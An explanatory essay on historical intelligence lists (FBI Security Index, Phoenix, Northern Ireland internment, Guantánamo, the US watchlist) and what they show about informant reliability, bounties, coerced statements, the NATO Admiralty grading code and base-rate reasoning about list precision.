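# Historical intelligence lists as evidence on source reliability and list inflation

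## What intelligence lists are and which programs left evidence

An intelligence list is a register of named people whom a security service wants to watch, detain or attack. Services build these lists largely from what they are told by informers, prisoners, local officials, neighbors and allied agencies. Some of these sources are well informed, while others are guessing, settling a score or seeking a reward. A list's quality depends heavily on whether the service can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. For a handful of programs, enough of the record is now public to check how well the service did this.

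One well-documented entry concerns Shawali Khan, who kept an oil shop in Kandahar, Afghanistan. In late October 2002 an informant told US Army intelligence collectors that Khan handled radio contact for a local cell of Hezb-i-Islami Gulbuddin, an Afghan militant group the US government regarded as an ally of al Qaeda and the Taliban. The collectors said this informant belonged to the cell and wanted to leave it. A second informant, who had not witnessed what he described, reported that Khan held meetings at the shop and had delivered a radio-controlled detonation device. A third, an Afghan official, passed on a sub-source's account of where the cell had laid mines. The collectors thought the information was good enough to act on. In mid-November US forces seized Khan at his shop at a time the first informant had given them, and by early 2003 he was in the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay,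 Cuba.

This history comes from Garland (2011), the federal appeals court opinion in *Khan v. Obama* on whether the United States could continue to detain Khan. A lower court had at first found the informants' reports too weak to justify detention by themselves, partly because the government would not identify the sources. The collectors then filed declarations explaining why they rated all three men reliable, including the third, whom they no longer remembered. For example, they said an explosives expert had examined a device from the first informant and recognized part of a detonator that an ordinary civilian would not have had. The lower court accepted these explanations, along with evidence from searches of Khan's home and shop, and the appeals court agreed. Khan's lawyers objected that the first two informants' information came from a single source. Garland wrote that this "may be correct"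 but saw no need to decide the question.

Khan always said that he was a shopkeeper and that corrupt Afghans had lied about him for money. In 2014 the United States sent him home with three other Afghans. PBS reported an official's statement that the government had discarded most, if not all, of the terrorism accusations against the four, while the Long War Journal's *4 Gitmo detainees transferred to Afghanistan are veteran insurgents, files allege* cited the allegations in their detainee files. Khan later sued to clear his name. According to JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit by former Guantanamo detainee* (2016), the government had by then changed its position on the credibility of some evidence it had withheld from his lawyers, but the judge dismissed the suit anyway. After some twelve years and several court proceedings, an outsider still cannot say with confidence whether the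 entry was right.

### The stages of a list program

A list program is an organized effort by a security service to name individuals for watching, detention or attack, with rules for adding and removing them. It begins with a report about a named person. An officer then grades the report, and should make two judgments in doing so. Source reliability is how far the service can trust the person reporting, given that person's record and access. Information credibility is how likely this particular report is to be true, whoever gave it. An honest source can pass on a false report, as Khan's second informant may have done.

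Next an analyst combines the reports on one person, and somebody nominates that person by proposing the name for the list and attaching the supporting reports. An official admits or rejects the nomination under a written rule. The Phoenix Program in South Vietnam required at least three separate reports from different agencies before an arrest order, according to the CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix and You Were Afraid* (1973), a briefing for a senior official facing confirmation hearings. The service then acts on the entry, by surveillance, arrest or attack, and counts the result, sometimes against a numerical target. Finally, someone reviews whether the name should stay on the list.

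Not every program had every stage. The FBI's Communist Index had no regular review for most of its existence. *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, attributed the index's growth to 17,783 names by 1958 to this lack of review. This is a case of list inflation, which is growth through entries that the list's own criteria or evidence do not justify. A paid informer can also inflate a list at the first stage, and an arrest quota can do so at the last.

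### What a wrong entry costs

The words "watchlist", "detention list" and "targeting list" are best kept apart by what happens to a person who should not be on them.

The usual consequence of being on a watchlist is delay. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General audited the US terrorist watchlist in 2007 and described consequences ranging from slightly longer screening to a missed flight or a long detention. People who merely resemble an entry are affected too. Between December 2003 and May 2007, the watchlist's call center logged more than 99,000 encounters in which an officer thought a name might match, and in 43.4 percent of them the person was someone else. Omissions can also cause harm, since a consular officer may give a visa to someone whose name never reached the screening system.

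A wrong entry on a detention list can keep a person detained for years. Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur who had fled China, arrived at Guantánamo in June 2002. A military tribunal classified him as an enemy combatant in 2004 and in the same decision called him "an attractive candidate for release". He was still there in June 2008, when the appeals court held in *Parhat v. Gates* (Garland, 2008) that the evidence did not support the classification.

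A mistake on a targeting list can get a person killed, and that person would have been the witness best placed to expose it. Someone detained by mistake can at least find a lawyer and argue their case.

Programs do not always fit one category. Phoenix led to arrests and defections as well as deaths. The FBI's Security Index listed people to be detained in a national emergency, but the mass arrests never happened. In practice, being listed meant surveillance, and agents checked the home and business addresses of the highest-priority people every three months.

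### Measuring a list

Suppose 10,000 adults live in a district and 100 of them secretly belong to an underground party. The police draw up a list of 200 people, 60 of whom are members.

The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the category, here 1 percent. Precision is the share of listed people who belong to it, here 60 out of 200, or 30 percent. Recall is the share of members whom the list catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. The police could truthfully report that they had identified most of the underground, even though most of the people on their list were innocent.

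The base rate matters more than people tend to expect. If equally skilled police worked in a district of the same size with only 10 members, they would again catch 60 percent of members, now 6 people, and wrongly list about 1.4 percent of everyone else, or about 141 people. Precision would fall to roughly 4 percent with no change in skill. Real base rates can be far lower. In 2007 US officials and police were screening about 270 million individuals a month against the terrorist watchlist.

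All of these figures depend on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who belongs to the category. The ground truth is known here because the example is invented. A machine-learning system learns from training labels, which are the answers attached to each case. If an engineer used the police list to label people as members or non-members, 140 of the 200 positive labels would be false and 40 real members would be labeled non-members.

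### The programs

Six programs supply most of the usable history.

In 1939 the FBI began listing people for custodial detention in a national emergency. In July 1943 the Attorney General told the Bureau that nothing in law justified such a list, but the Bureau renamed it the Security Index and kept using it. According to GAO, the index held about 26,000 names in November 1954. Its last successor closed in January 1976.

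In the Soviet mass operations of 1937–38, the secret police, the NKVD, gave each region quotas of people to shoot and people to send to camps, and local officers found names to fill them. Historians gained access to the orders after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Phoenix Program (Phung Hoang in Vietnamese) grew out of coordination efforts that began in 1967, and it ran until the end of 1972. It pooled what South Vietnamese police, soldiers and their American advisers knew about the "Viet Cong infrastructure", the civilian organization behind the communist insurgency. Its managers counted "neutralizations", their term for suspects killed, captured or induced to defect.

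On 9 August 1971, British soldiers in Northern Ireland arrested more than 300 people for internment (detention without trial). The soldiers worked from lists that drew heavily on police Special Branch files. Internment lasted until December 1975, and the European Court of Human Rights examined it in a 1978 judgment.

The Guantánamo detainee files hold informant reports, interrogation summaries and assessments of the men the United States has held there since 2002. Starting in 2004, panels of three officers reviewed the detainees' status. After the Supreme Court ruled in June 2008 that detainees could challenge their detention in federal court, judges began to test the files as evidence.

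The US terrorist watchlist dates from a presidential directive of September 2003, which ordered the merger of at least a dozen separate lists. By April 2007 it contained over 700,000 records, though one person can have several records.

### What survives, and how it leans

These programs can serve as evidence because outsiders eventually gained access to their records. Congress sent auditors into the FBI, an inspector general tested watchlist records one by one, and judges made the government defend individual entries. An electronic database of 73,712 suspects survives from the Phoenix program, and *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyzes it in detail.

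The CIA briefing on Phoenix is a good source for the program's official rules but a poor one for how often people followed them, because the CIA prepared it to help William Colby, who had overseen the program, answer hostile questions in the Senate. Court opinions are better evidence of practice because a lawyer argued the other side, but they cover only people who lived long enough to sue and had counsel.

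The record is skewed towards failure because scandals prompt audits, while lists that worked quietly go unexamined and their sources may still need protection. Finlayson (2007), in *Counterinsurgency*, a sympathetic account by a retired Marine colonel, complained that secrecy had left the press with Phoenix stories that were often anecdotal or false, and that few objective analyses existed. This complaint was fair, though secrecy also hid abuses. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) placed the truth somewhere between the claims of the program's admirers and those of its critics. The public record of Khan's case is skewed in a similar way. The court called one of the reports on items from his properties the most incriminating of all, but the public version of the opinion blacks out the report's contents. Readers can therefore see all of the contestable informant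 evidence but very little of the stronger evidence.

Prevention is even harder to document. GAO estimated that only 1.3 percent of the 17,528 cases on individuals that ten FBI offices handled in 1974 ended in conviction, and that 2.7 percent gave the Bureau advance knowledge of planned activity. But GAO conceded that nobody could rule out that continuous coverage had stopped groups from achieving their aims.

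Ground truth is the scarcest kind of evidence, though the other side's archives occasionally provide it. *Fog of War* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2016) cites British records indicating that very few of the people whom the Irish Republican Army killed as suspected informers between 1916 and 1923 had in fact informed for the British. More often the best available check is the service's own later opinion. The GAO auditors sampled 797 FBI investigations of individuals and sorted them by the strength of the initial evidence. The FBI went on to establish that the person was a leader, a member or prone to violence in 81 percent of the cases that began with hard evidence, 49 percent of those with medium evidence and 12 percent of those with soft evidence. This is about as close to an outcome test as the public record offers, and it suggests that the initial evidence was informative. However, the FBI itself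 judged the outcomes, failing to establish a link does not prove innocence, and the Attorney General had denied the auditors proper access to the files.

The same scarcity is why this history bears on artificial intelligence. A security list looks to an engineer like ready-made training data because it records dozens of facts about each of thousands of people, along with the service's decision about them. A classifier trained on it will reproduce those decisions, including the service's mistakes about whom to believe. Using a language model to summarize raw reports raises the question that the court left open in Khan's case, of whether two informants amount to two sources. Nothing in the list marks the bad entries, and even careful people misread such data. Kalyvas and Kocher concluded from the Phoenix database that unconfirmed suspects were far more likely to be killed than confirmed ones.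 Douglass traced that result to a file conversion that had turned blank fields into "No" for 48,074 people, and software trained on the converted file would have treated those entries as facts.

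## How names reach a list: informers, payments and coerced statements

Kalyvas and Kocher misread the Phoenix database, but Kalyvas's account of how names reach an army rests on other evidence, mostly archives, memoirs and interviews from many civil wars. Kalyvas (2006) argues in *A Theory of Irregular War I* and the chapters that follow it that armies most often learn about individuals from people who volunteer the information. A few of these people are informers with regular pay and a handler. More often, a civilian with no such arrangement accuses a particular person, which Kalyvas calls denunciation.

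People denounce others out of conviction, spite, greed or fear, and sometimes because the enemy wants a name on the list. The motive affects what kind of mistake the report may contain and whether another report would expose it. A second report corrects a mistake only if its source was unlikely to make the same one.

### Conviction and grudges

Some people report others because they believe in the cause. A student who worked for the Vietcong said he had denounced his friends because he saw them as the enemy and wanted peace. Sincere informants still mistake one man for another. Asking more people helps catch these mistakes if they saw the man themselves, but it does little to correct hearsay. Kalyvas cites the anthropologist Joseba Zulaika, who investigated a Basque village's beliefs about a presumed informer and found that what the villagers took to be firmly established facts were plainly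 false. An officer who interviewed ten of those villagers could have collected ten matching false reports.

Punishing people can lead others to believe they were guilty. One Algerian recalled hearing that the FLN, the nationalist insurgents fighting France, had killed people nobody had suspected. The neighbors concluded that the victims must have been traitors, since the FLN had executed them.

Kalyvas calls a denunciation malicious when the motive is mainly personal. CIA officials in Vietnam knew that the people naming Vietcong members also had personal enemies, such as men who had insulted their sisters or farmers who had not repaid a loan. But a report made out of a grudge can still be true. During the Second World War, a woman told the Germans that British agents passed through the Norwegian village of Telavaag. She had not received her share of the coffee the agents brought, but her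 information was correct, and the Germans burned the village down.

When informers act on grudges, they report people who have enemies, whether or not those people have joined anything. Someone with several enemies can attract several false reports from accusers who have never spoken to each other. Other evidence can then seem to confirm the accusation. In one Greek village that Kalyvas studied, insurgents killed the mayor, probably after he was denounced by the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry. The mayor had also met the occupation authorities often, as any mayor would have, and Kalyvas thinks this may have been the deciding factor.

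### Why armies attract false accusations

In a civil war without front lines, fighters hide among civilians. An army from outside the district needs names, cannot tell whether the ones it gets are accurate, and is ready to act on them anyway. This gives anyone with a private enemy a rare chance to have the army attack that person for them.

Relying on local people to judge accusations sometimes works. A member of a rebel committee in a Greek village told Kalyvas about a young man who kept accusing a girl's brother of speaking against the organization. The committee member knew that the brother had come between the couple, and ignored the accusations. But local agents have feuds and interests of their own. In one Guatemalan town, the army's agents staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls to convince the army that rebels had infiltrated the town, which let the agents run a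 protection racket. Agents from elsewhere have fewer scores to settle, but they know less about the people involved and so are less able to judge the accusations.

Kalyvas thinks fear of retaliation is the main restraint on denunciation, and uses a small model to explain why. Villager A supports the army and villager B supports the insurgents. If A denounces B and the army kills B, B's family may denounce A to the insurgents. Let *x* be the value to A of B's death, *y* the loss to A from being killed, and *q* the probability that the family gets A killed. A denounces B when *x* is at least *q* times *y*. In Kalyvas's example, *x* is 33 and *y* is 100, so A denounces B if the risk of retaliation is 33 percent or less. That risk falls as the army's control of the village grows, because the insurgents become harder for the family to reach and less able to act.

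The model predicts that hardly anyone will denounce a neighbor where the two sides are evenly matched, even though many people there are secretly helping one side or the other. Where the army dominates but lacks full control, denouncing someone becomes safe and there are still real opponents to find. Where the army has full control, denouncing is safest and reports are easy to collect, but almost no opponents are left. The base-rate problem therefore applies again, and a sensible army will ignore the accusations because most of them will be false.

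Fear of retaliation is a rather poor filter for truth, since it deters honest witnesses as well as liars. It may deter liars somewhat more, because a denounced person's family can often guess who held a grudge against them, while a secret political tip is harder to trace. Armies weaken even this effect by promising informers anonymity. Hooded informers who point out suspects appear in most civil wars, and few people would come forward without the hood. In the Iraqi town of Tal Afar, US commanders planned to show local sheikhs a list of 1,400 people with possible insurgent connections, but dropped the idea because few sheikhs would confirm or deny a name in front of other Iraqis.

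In Kenya in the 1950s, the British cross-checked accusations by parading suspects before several hooded informers, reasoning that two or three of them would recognize any real insurgent. Kalyvas also cites evidence that accusations there needed no corroboration, so the practice was evidently uneven. Some organizations punished liars. The German army in the occupied Soviet Union had false accusers whipped in front of their villages. In 1941 the Gestapo found that spouses were using it to get rid of each other, and began asking married accusers under oath whether they were planning a divorce. Checks like these require staff and secure control of the area, and Kalyvas found very few effective ones in civil wars.

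Most of this evidence is anecdotal and biased. In Greece Kalyvas met people who admitted to violence but nobody who admitted to denouncing anyone, so what is known about informers' motives comes largely from victims, handlers and neighbors. Soldiers who have raided the wrong house also readily blame a feud. Counts are scarce. By the summer of 2000 Peru had released 1,089 people whom its antiterrorism courts had wrongly convicted of helping rebels, but without the total number of convictions this gives no error rate. Kalyvas seems right to conclude that nobody can estimate the overall share of false accusations.

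### Reports for sale

A person with a grudge at least has to know the victim. Someone who reports for money need not know anything.

After 1945, Western intelligence services had great difficulty getting agents into the Soviet bloc, and groups of exiles offered to supply intelligence instead. *Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024) follows one of these groups, the Association of Hungarian Veterans, which turned out to be a "paper mill", the trade's name for a group that sells worthless or invented intelligence. Such groups lost most of their good sources, and communist security services penetrated them. US intelligence had cut them off by the mid-1950s.

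The CIA had made fabricated intelligence easy to sell. A draft agency history says it was recruiting agents by the hundreds and, by mid-1952, had "too much money and too many people". The problem was well enough known that an internal CIA memorandum, *Paper Mills, Fabrications, and Source Control* (1952), addressed it that year. Richard Helms, who later led the agency, came to believe that at least half the information in its files on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe was false. This was his own judgment, not the result of an audit, but he had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

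The mills sold general reports about the Soviet bloc, not names for arrest lists, but the lesson about payment also applies to those lists. Sellers invent what the buyer asks for, so their reports tend to fit what the buyer already believes. Buying more reports brings in more fabricated ones, and a mill that sold one story to two services would make each service's report appear to be confirmed by the other's.

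Rewards for captives have a similar effect. Suppose that in the invented district from earlier, with 100 party members among 10,000 adults, unpaid informants name 50 people, 30 of them members. The police then post a reward and receive 200 more names, 20 of them members. Recall rises from 30 to 50 percent, but precision falls from 60 to 20 percent, and the number of innocent people on the list grows from 20 to 200.

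### Bounties and the Guantánamo files

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States offered rewards on a large scale in Afghanistan and Pakistan for help in catching al Qaeda and Taliban members. One leaflet promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams" and millions of dollars. Another advertised a reward of about $4,285. *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues, 2006) reprinted these leaflets alongside an analysis of 517 summaries of evidence that the government had prepared for its review panels. The two lead authors were lawyers for two of the detainees.

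Their best-known finding overstates how many detainees were arrested by Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan militia coalition allied with the United States, and handed over at a time of large bounties. The reported figure of 86 percent is a share of the 56 percent of files that identify a captor, or a little under half of all the files. The finding that US forces had captured only 5 percent is better supported.

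The Pentagon asked the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US Army's academy, to review the same files and address the criticisms. Felter and Brachman (2007), in *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries*, dropped one duplicate and found 25 men captured by US forces, again about 5 percent. They attributed 110 captures to Pakistan's government and 48 to the Northern Alliance. The Pakistani figure is well below the Seton Hall team's 36 percent, probably because that team also counted anyone captured in Pakistan, whoever made the arrest. Felter and Brachman could not identify the captor in 286 files.

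The two teams disagreed much more about how dangerous the men were. Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall reported that the government accused only 45 percent of a hostile act, while Felter and Brachman put 73 percent in their highest category, "demonstrated threat". Denbeaux and colleagues followed the government's own heading for hostile acts. Felter and Brachman also counted training camps, training in weapons heavier than rifles, and activities such as guarding a post. A follow-up by Seton Hall (2007) found 21 files alleging that the man had ever been on a battlefield, whereas Felter and Brachman counted 104 men who had manned front lines, so the teams must have used these terms differently.

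Each side had a stake in the result. Felter told the New York Times that the West Point study was independent but acknowledged that military officials had wanted to contest the Seton Hall report, according to Opinio Juris' *The Specific Costs of Arbitrary Detention and Torture* (2007), a hostile commentary that called the study propaganda. The West Point study notes that its staff worked closely with the Pentagon's detainee office on the coding.

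Neither study tested whether the allegations were true, so neither can show whether the bounties filled Guantánamo with the wrong people. The Seton Hall Center for Policy and Research said it accepted everything the government alleged, and Felter and Brachman wrote that they could not judge the accuracy of the data. If a summary alleges that a man trained at a certain camp, the allegation looks the same whether it came from a captured roster or from the person who sold him. To measure the effect of the bounties, a researcher would need to know who handed over each man, what they received, and how much of the accusation came from them. The clearest known errors concern the Uighurs, the group Huzaifa Parhat belonged to. Denbeaux and colleagues report that the United States paid bounties for Uighurs who were not enemy combatants.

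### Fear and coerced statements

People also name others out of fear. Some accuse a neighbor to clear themselves, and prisoners may say whatever will end the interrogation. False statements made this way typically agree with what the questioner already believes. If two interrogators share a theory, two frightened prisoners are likely to confirm it even if it is false, so a third confirmation would not make it more credible.

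The Los Angeles Times' *Most 'Arrested by Mistake'* reported allegations that Iraqi police working under the US-led occupation beat suspects with cables and forced them to sign confessions. A Brookings study of the Guantánamo population noted that detainees' lawyers had suggested some later statements repeated what the men had first said under duress. A file might then contain two confessions from different dates that both originated in the same coercion, even if the second was given calmly.

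Accounts differ on how often coercion yields the truth. Kalyvas cites interviews with Americans and Vietnamese who worked in intelligence during the Vietnam War. Some thought torture was effective when soldiers needed information at once. Most of the US advisers could not tell whether it had produced anything useful, and many of those who knew enough to check prisoners' statements thought it often produced falsehoods. Kalyvas concedes that hard evidence is missing but argues that nobody would use torture if it always failed. That argument is weak, since interrogators who cannot check the answers would not notice when it failed.

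Fear of false accusation can also make a list accurate after the fact, by driving people to join the group they fear being accused of belonging to. A village chief in Vietnam said that government officials tortured people until they confessed, so many villagers joined the Vietcong without liking them, only to avoid arrest. A later check would have found that these villagers were Vietcong.

### The estimate from Iraq

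Some coalition military intelligence officers believed that 70 to 90 percent of the people detained in Iraq "had been arrested by mistake", according to the Red Cross (ICRC) *Report on the Treatment by the Coalition Forces of Prisoners of War* (2004), as quoted in The Namibian. This is the most quoted figure for mistaken detention. The ICRC visited prisoners in Iraq between March and November 2003, and its report was confidential until someone leaked it.

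This figure is an estimate, and the quoted passage does not give the number of officers, their method or what they meant by a mistake. Still, the officers were on the side making the arrests and had no obvious motive to inflate the figure. *Mistreatment Of Detainees Went Beyond*, a press report, provides a rough comparison. Of 43,000 Iraqis imprisoned at some point in the occupation, US officials had referred about 600, or 1.4 percent, to Iraqi authorities for prosecution. However, an army may have grounds to hold someone it cannot prosecute.

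Even if the estimate is right, it does not measure how often informants were wrong. The Red Cross also found that soldiers sometimes arrested every adult man in a house, including the elderly and the sick. In a house with five men, an accurate tip about one could therefore lead to four mistaken arrests. Bad tips also contributed, and Kalyvas quotes an American in Iraq who said that one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. But nobody has separated the mistaken arrests caused by bad tips from those caused by arresting every man in a house.

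### Suspicion planted by an enemy

An opponent who knows that an intelligence service acts on reports can plant some. This is the hardest error to fix by collecting more reports, because the opponent can feed several channels at once and choose the names of people whose loss will do the most damage. The tactic works on any person or software that treats the arrival of a report as evidence. The remedy is to find out where each report came from and who could have planted it.

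Kalyvas briefly describes a case from the Algerian war in which a local FLN commander reportedly had as many as 3,000 men and women executed in 1958 and 1959, most of them innocent, after the French had skillfully encouraged suspicion among Algerians. It is hard to know how much the French contributed to the purge, because insurgents live in constant fear of betrayal. In the Philippines, communist guerrillas killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988 because they feared informers. Kalyvas also notes that the Algerian rebels had begun to check denunciations more rigorously in 1957–58, about when the purge began.

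## Grading sources and reports

The officer who takes down an accusation often knows things his superiors won't learn, such as whether the informant was right last time or is in a dispute with the man he is naming. NATO forces and many other services reduce that knowledge to a letter and a number. The system is called the Admiralty Code because the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War. According to the training company SANS, the Admiralty wanted a uniform standard because it had to compare reports of the same observation that often arrived weeks or months apart.

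The letter grades the source and the number grades the report. The table below shortens the definitions in NATO's 2003 standard, as Dragos transcribed them in *STANAG 2511*.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: a tried and trusted source | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: it certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
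| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, but with some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely enough, but nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasionally used before, and worth some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behavior |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behavior |
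| E | Unreliable: used before, and worth no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behavior |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

Graders must judge the letter and the number independently. An improbable story from a trusted source gets an A5, and a known liar's report gets an E1 if other people confirm it.

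The labels have changed over the years. The US Army's 1971 manual called the number scale "accuracy", and in newer versions a 1 means "completely credible" instead of "confirmed by other sources". These labels are not equivalent, because an officer can find a story completely credible without any confirmation.

### A B2 report from field to analyst

Suppose an informer in the invented district from earlier tells a police handler that a carpenter collects dues for the underground party. The informer has been right several times before and wrong once, so the handler writes B. The handler opens the carpenter's file and finds two older reports that he handles party money. If the handler were certain that someone else had supplied them, the new report would get a 1, but the file doesn't identify the sources, so the handler writes 2. If nobody had ever reported on the carpenter, the handler would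 probably have written 6.

An analyst at headquarters receives the report marked "B2" and without the informer's name. The analyst may never speak to the handler and has to work out what the handler meant by the grade. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, lists three things an analyst learns from a B2: the source has a strong record, the information is consistent with other reporting, and nobody has independently confirmed it. But under the 2003 definitions, information that merely fits what the service already knows gets a 3, while a 2 requires enough earlier reporting to make the claim likely. So two people who know the code can still disagree about how much support a 2 implies.

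The handler's B describes only the informer, even if he never saw the carpenter take any money and heard about it from a cousin. The researchers Irwin and Mandel criticized the NATO standard in 2019 for not separating first-hand from second-hand sources and for ignoring whether a source is competent to judge the matter. In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker takes up their critique and proposes tracing each report back through its chain of sources and multiplying their reliabilities. If the informer correctly passes on 90 percent of what he hears, and the cousin is right half the time, the report is 45 percent reliable, ignoring errors that happen to cancel out.

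### Bad is not the same as unknown

An officer grades a source E if the service has used it and found it unreliable, and F if the service has never used it. Reading the letters as a ranking from best to worst would therefore wrongly place an untested source below one known to be unreliable. Similarly, a report gets a 5 if it contradicts what the service already has, and a 6 if the service has nothing to compare it with.

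F may be the most important grade for list programs, because few of the civilians who denounce someone have a record as informants. Under the rules, a first-time accuser gets an F, however honest, and if nobody has reported on the accused before, the report is an F6. Such a report could easily be true, but the grade doesn't help an official decide whether to arrest anyone. The code works best for professional agents who report many times on subjects the service can check, and most denunciations don't come from such agents.

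A 5 is also weaker evidence of falsehood than its label suggests. Tucker objects that the number scale mixes two criteria. The top grades depend on whether separate sources agree, while grades 3 to 5 depend on how well the report fits what the service already believes. If the service's file is wrong, a correct report that contradicts it gets a 5. This might have happened to a report from a Basque villager who contradicted the false story about the informer.

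Intelligence services have made mistakes by relying too much on either their earlier beliefs or their sources. Tucker argues that Israeli analysts fell back on their earlier beliefs when they ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's plan to attack in 1973. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible the story was to begin with.

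### Whether graders keep the two judgments apart

Officers mostly do not grade a source's reliability and a report's accuracy independently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarizes a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of reports that officers filed during a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Of those that did, 87 percent had a matching pair (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74 percent were B2.

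A grade that three quarters of reports share does little to help anyone choose between them. Irwin and Mandel, as Tucker quotes them, suggest that B2 is "the accountability sweet spot" because it presents the information as valuable and the source as trustworthy without sounding overconfident. An officer who writes A1 will have to answer for it if the report is false, and one who writes D4 may have to explain why the report was worth sending. This is a plausible guess about motives, but the exercise cannot confirm it. The reports in the exercise may also have resembled each other more than real ones do.

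Training did not obviously fix the problem. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' number about half the time and with their letter about one time in seven. A flow chart that broke the decision into simple questions made no difference. The higher rate of disagreement on the number suggests that officers find it harder to judge the report than the source. They may fall back on the letter when choosing the number. According to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Miron and colleagues found in 1978 that graders may use the source's reliability as a cue for the report's credibility but not the reverse.

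Samet tested 37 Army captains who were close to finishing a career course for intelligence officers. In one task, they imagined that a computer fault had erased one of the two grades and estimated it from the other. Ten captains followed the manual and treated the two grades as unrelated. The other 27 expected a B to come with a 2, a C with a 3, and so on. When asked whether they could make the two judgments independently, 24 captains said no and 13 said yes.

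Samet thought the majority were being reasonable. When an officer has nothing else to go on, the best estimate of whether a report is true is how often its source has been right. This seems correct, so many matching grades do not prove that officers were careless. But the analyst cannot tell where the 2 came from. The handler may have checked the file and found support for the story, or may have had no file and based the 2 on the source's B. In the second case, an analyst who treats "usually reliable" and "probably true" as separate evidence for the report counts the informer's record twice.

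### How differently people read the same grade

Samet also asked the captains to imagine a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day and to estimate the chance that it was true, first for each combination of letter and number and then for each letter or number alone. They did this in two sessions two weeks apart. Samet left out F and 6, because no probability could sensibly represent them, and excluded 12 officers who gave incoherent answers.

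On average, the captains gave a B2 report an 81 percent chance of being true. They relied much more on the number than on the letter. A drop of one step on the number scale lowered their estimate by about 15 points, compared with about 7 points on the letter scale. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) about a 75 percent chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38 percent chance.

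The captains' individual estimates varied widely around these averages. They ranged from 55 to 90 percent for "usually reliable" and from 40 to 80 percent for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". At least one captain took "completely reliable" to mean right about two times in three, and at least one thought that an "unreliable" source was right more than half the time. A source that one officer graded E could therefore be more reliable than a source that another officer graded C. The captains had some knowledge of the scales, but they scored only 64 percent on a quiz about the labels.

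Two people who read a grade differently could still each be consistent. To test this, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, showed small groups of intelligence analysts the same grades twice and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The analysts' two answers were closer when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1, as would be expected if people find conflicting signals hard to combine.

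Kelly and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, tried to repeat this result with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Each person rated six combinations of grades for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and likelihood of use on scales from 0 to 100, and gave three of these ratings twice. This time people were most consistent when the letter and number moderately agreed, as in A3 or C1. The analysts were least consistent when the grades matched perfectly.

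The reversal came largely from a change in scoring. Matched grades tend to draw answers near 0 or 100, and the 2023 scoring rule counted differences between such answers as smaller errors. Kelly and colleagues used a rule with a slight bias in the opposite direction, and when they rescored the 2023 data with it, the earlier finding disappeared. The new result may therefore also depend partly on its scoring rule. The fairest comparison is between grades that draw similar average answers, such as C3 against A5 and E1. People were significantly more consistent on C3 than on E1, but not significantly more consistent than on A5. It is still unclear whether clashing grades confuse readers.

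The public read the grades in much the same way as the analysts, although only 13 percent of them had come across the scales before, compared with 62 percent of the analysts. Any training the analysts had received therefore did not noticeably change how they understood the grades. The letter affected ratings of trustworthiness more than the number did, but the two affected the other ratings about equally. This contradicts Samet, whose captains relied heavily on the number. Kelly and colleagues suggest the results differed because the captains had a concrete scenario to think about. The labels may also have contributed, since the captains read a 1 as "confirmed by other sources", and confirmation is a good reason to believe a report even from a bad source.

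None of these three experiments could test whether people read the grades correctly, because the reports were hypothetical and had no right answer. To find out how often B2 reports are true, a service would have to collect its old ones and count how many proved true.

### From a grade to a probability

Even a perfectly clear grade is not yet a probability that the accused person is guilty. To get one, an analyst needs two things: the base rate among people like the accused, and how strongly this report points to guilt. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them is

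odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report.

In the invented district, 100 of the 10,000 adults belong to the party, so the odds that a randomly chosen adult is a member are 1 to 99. A source graded B names the carpenter, and the analyst has no other information. The captains put a B at 73 percent on average, with answers ranging from 55 to 90 percent, but the analyst still has to decide what that figure is a percentage of.

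A figure of 73 percent could describe the source's track record, meaning that 73 percent of the people he names are party members. It could also describe his skill at recognizing members, meaning that he correctly classifies 73 percent of the district's adults, with the same accuracy for members and non-members. If it describes recognition skill, the likelihood ratio is 0.73 divided by 0.27, or 2.7. If it describes his track record, the ratio is 99 times as large, because he has picked out members from a population where they are rare.

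| What the officer takes B to mean | Likelihood ratio, as track record | Chance the carpenter is a member | Likelihood ratio, as recognition | Chance the carpenter is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 121 | 55 percent | 1.2 | 1.2 percent |
| 73 percent | 268 | 73 percent | 2.7 | 2.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 891 | 90 percent | 9 | 8.3 percent |

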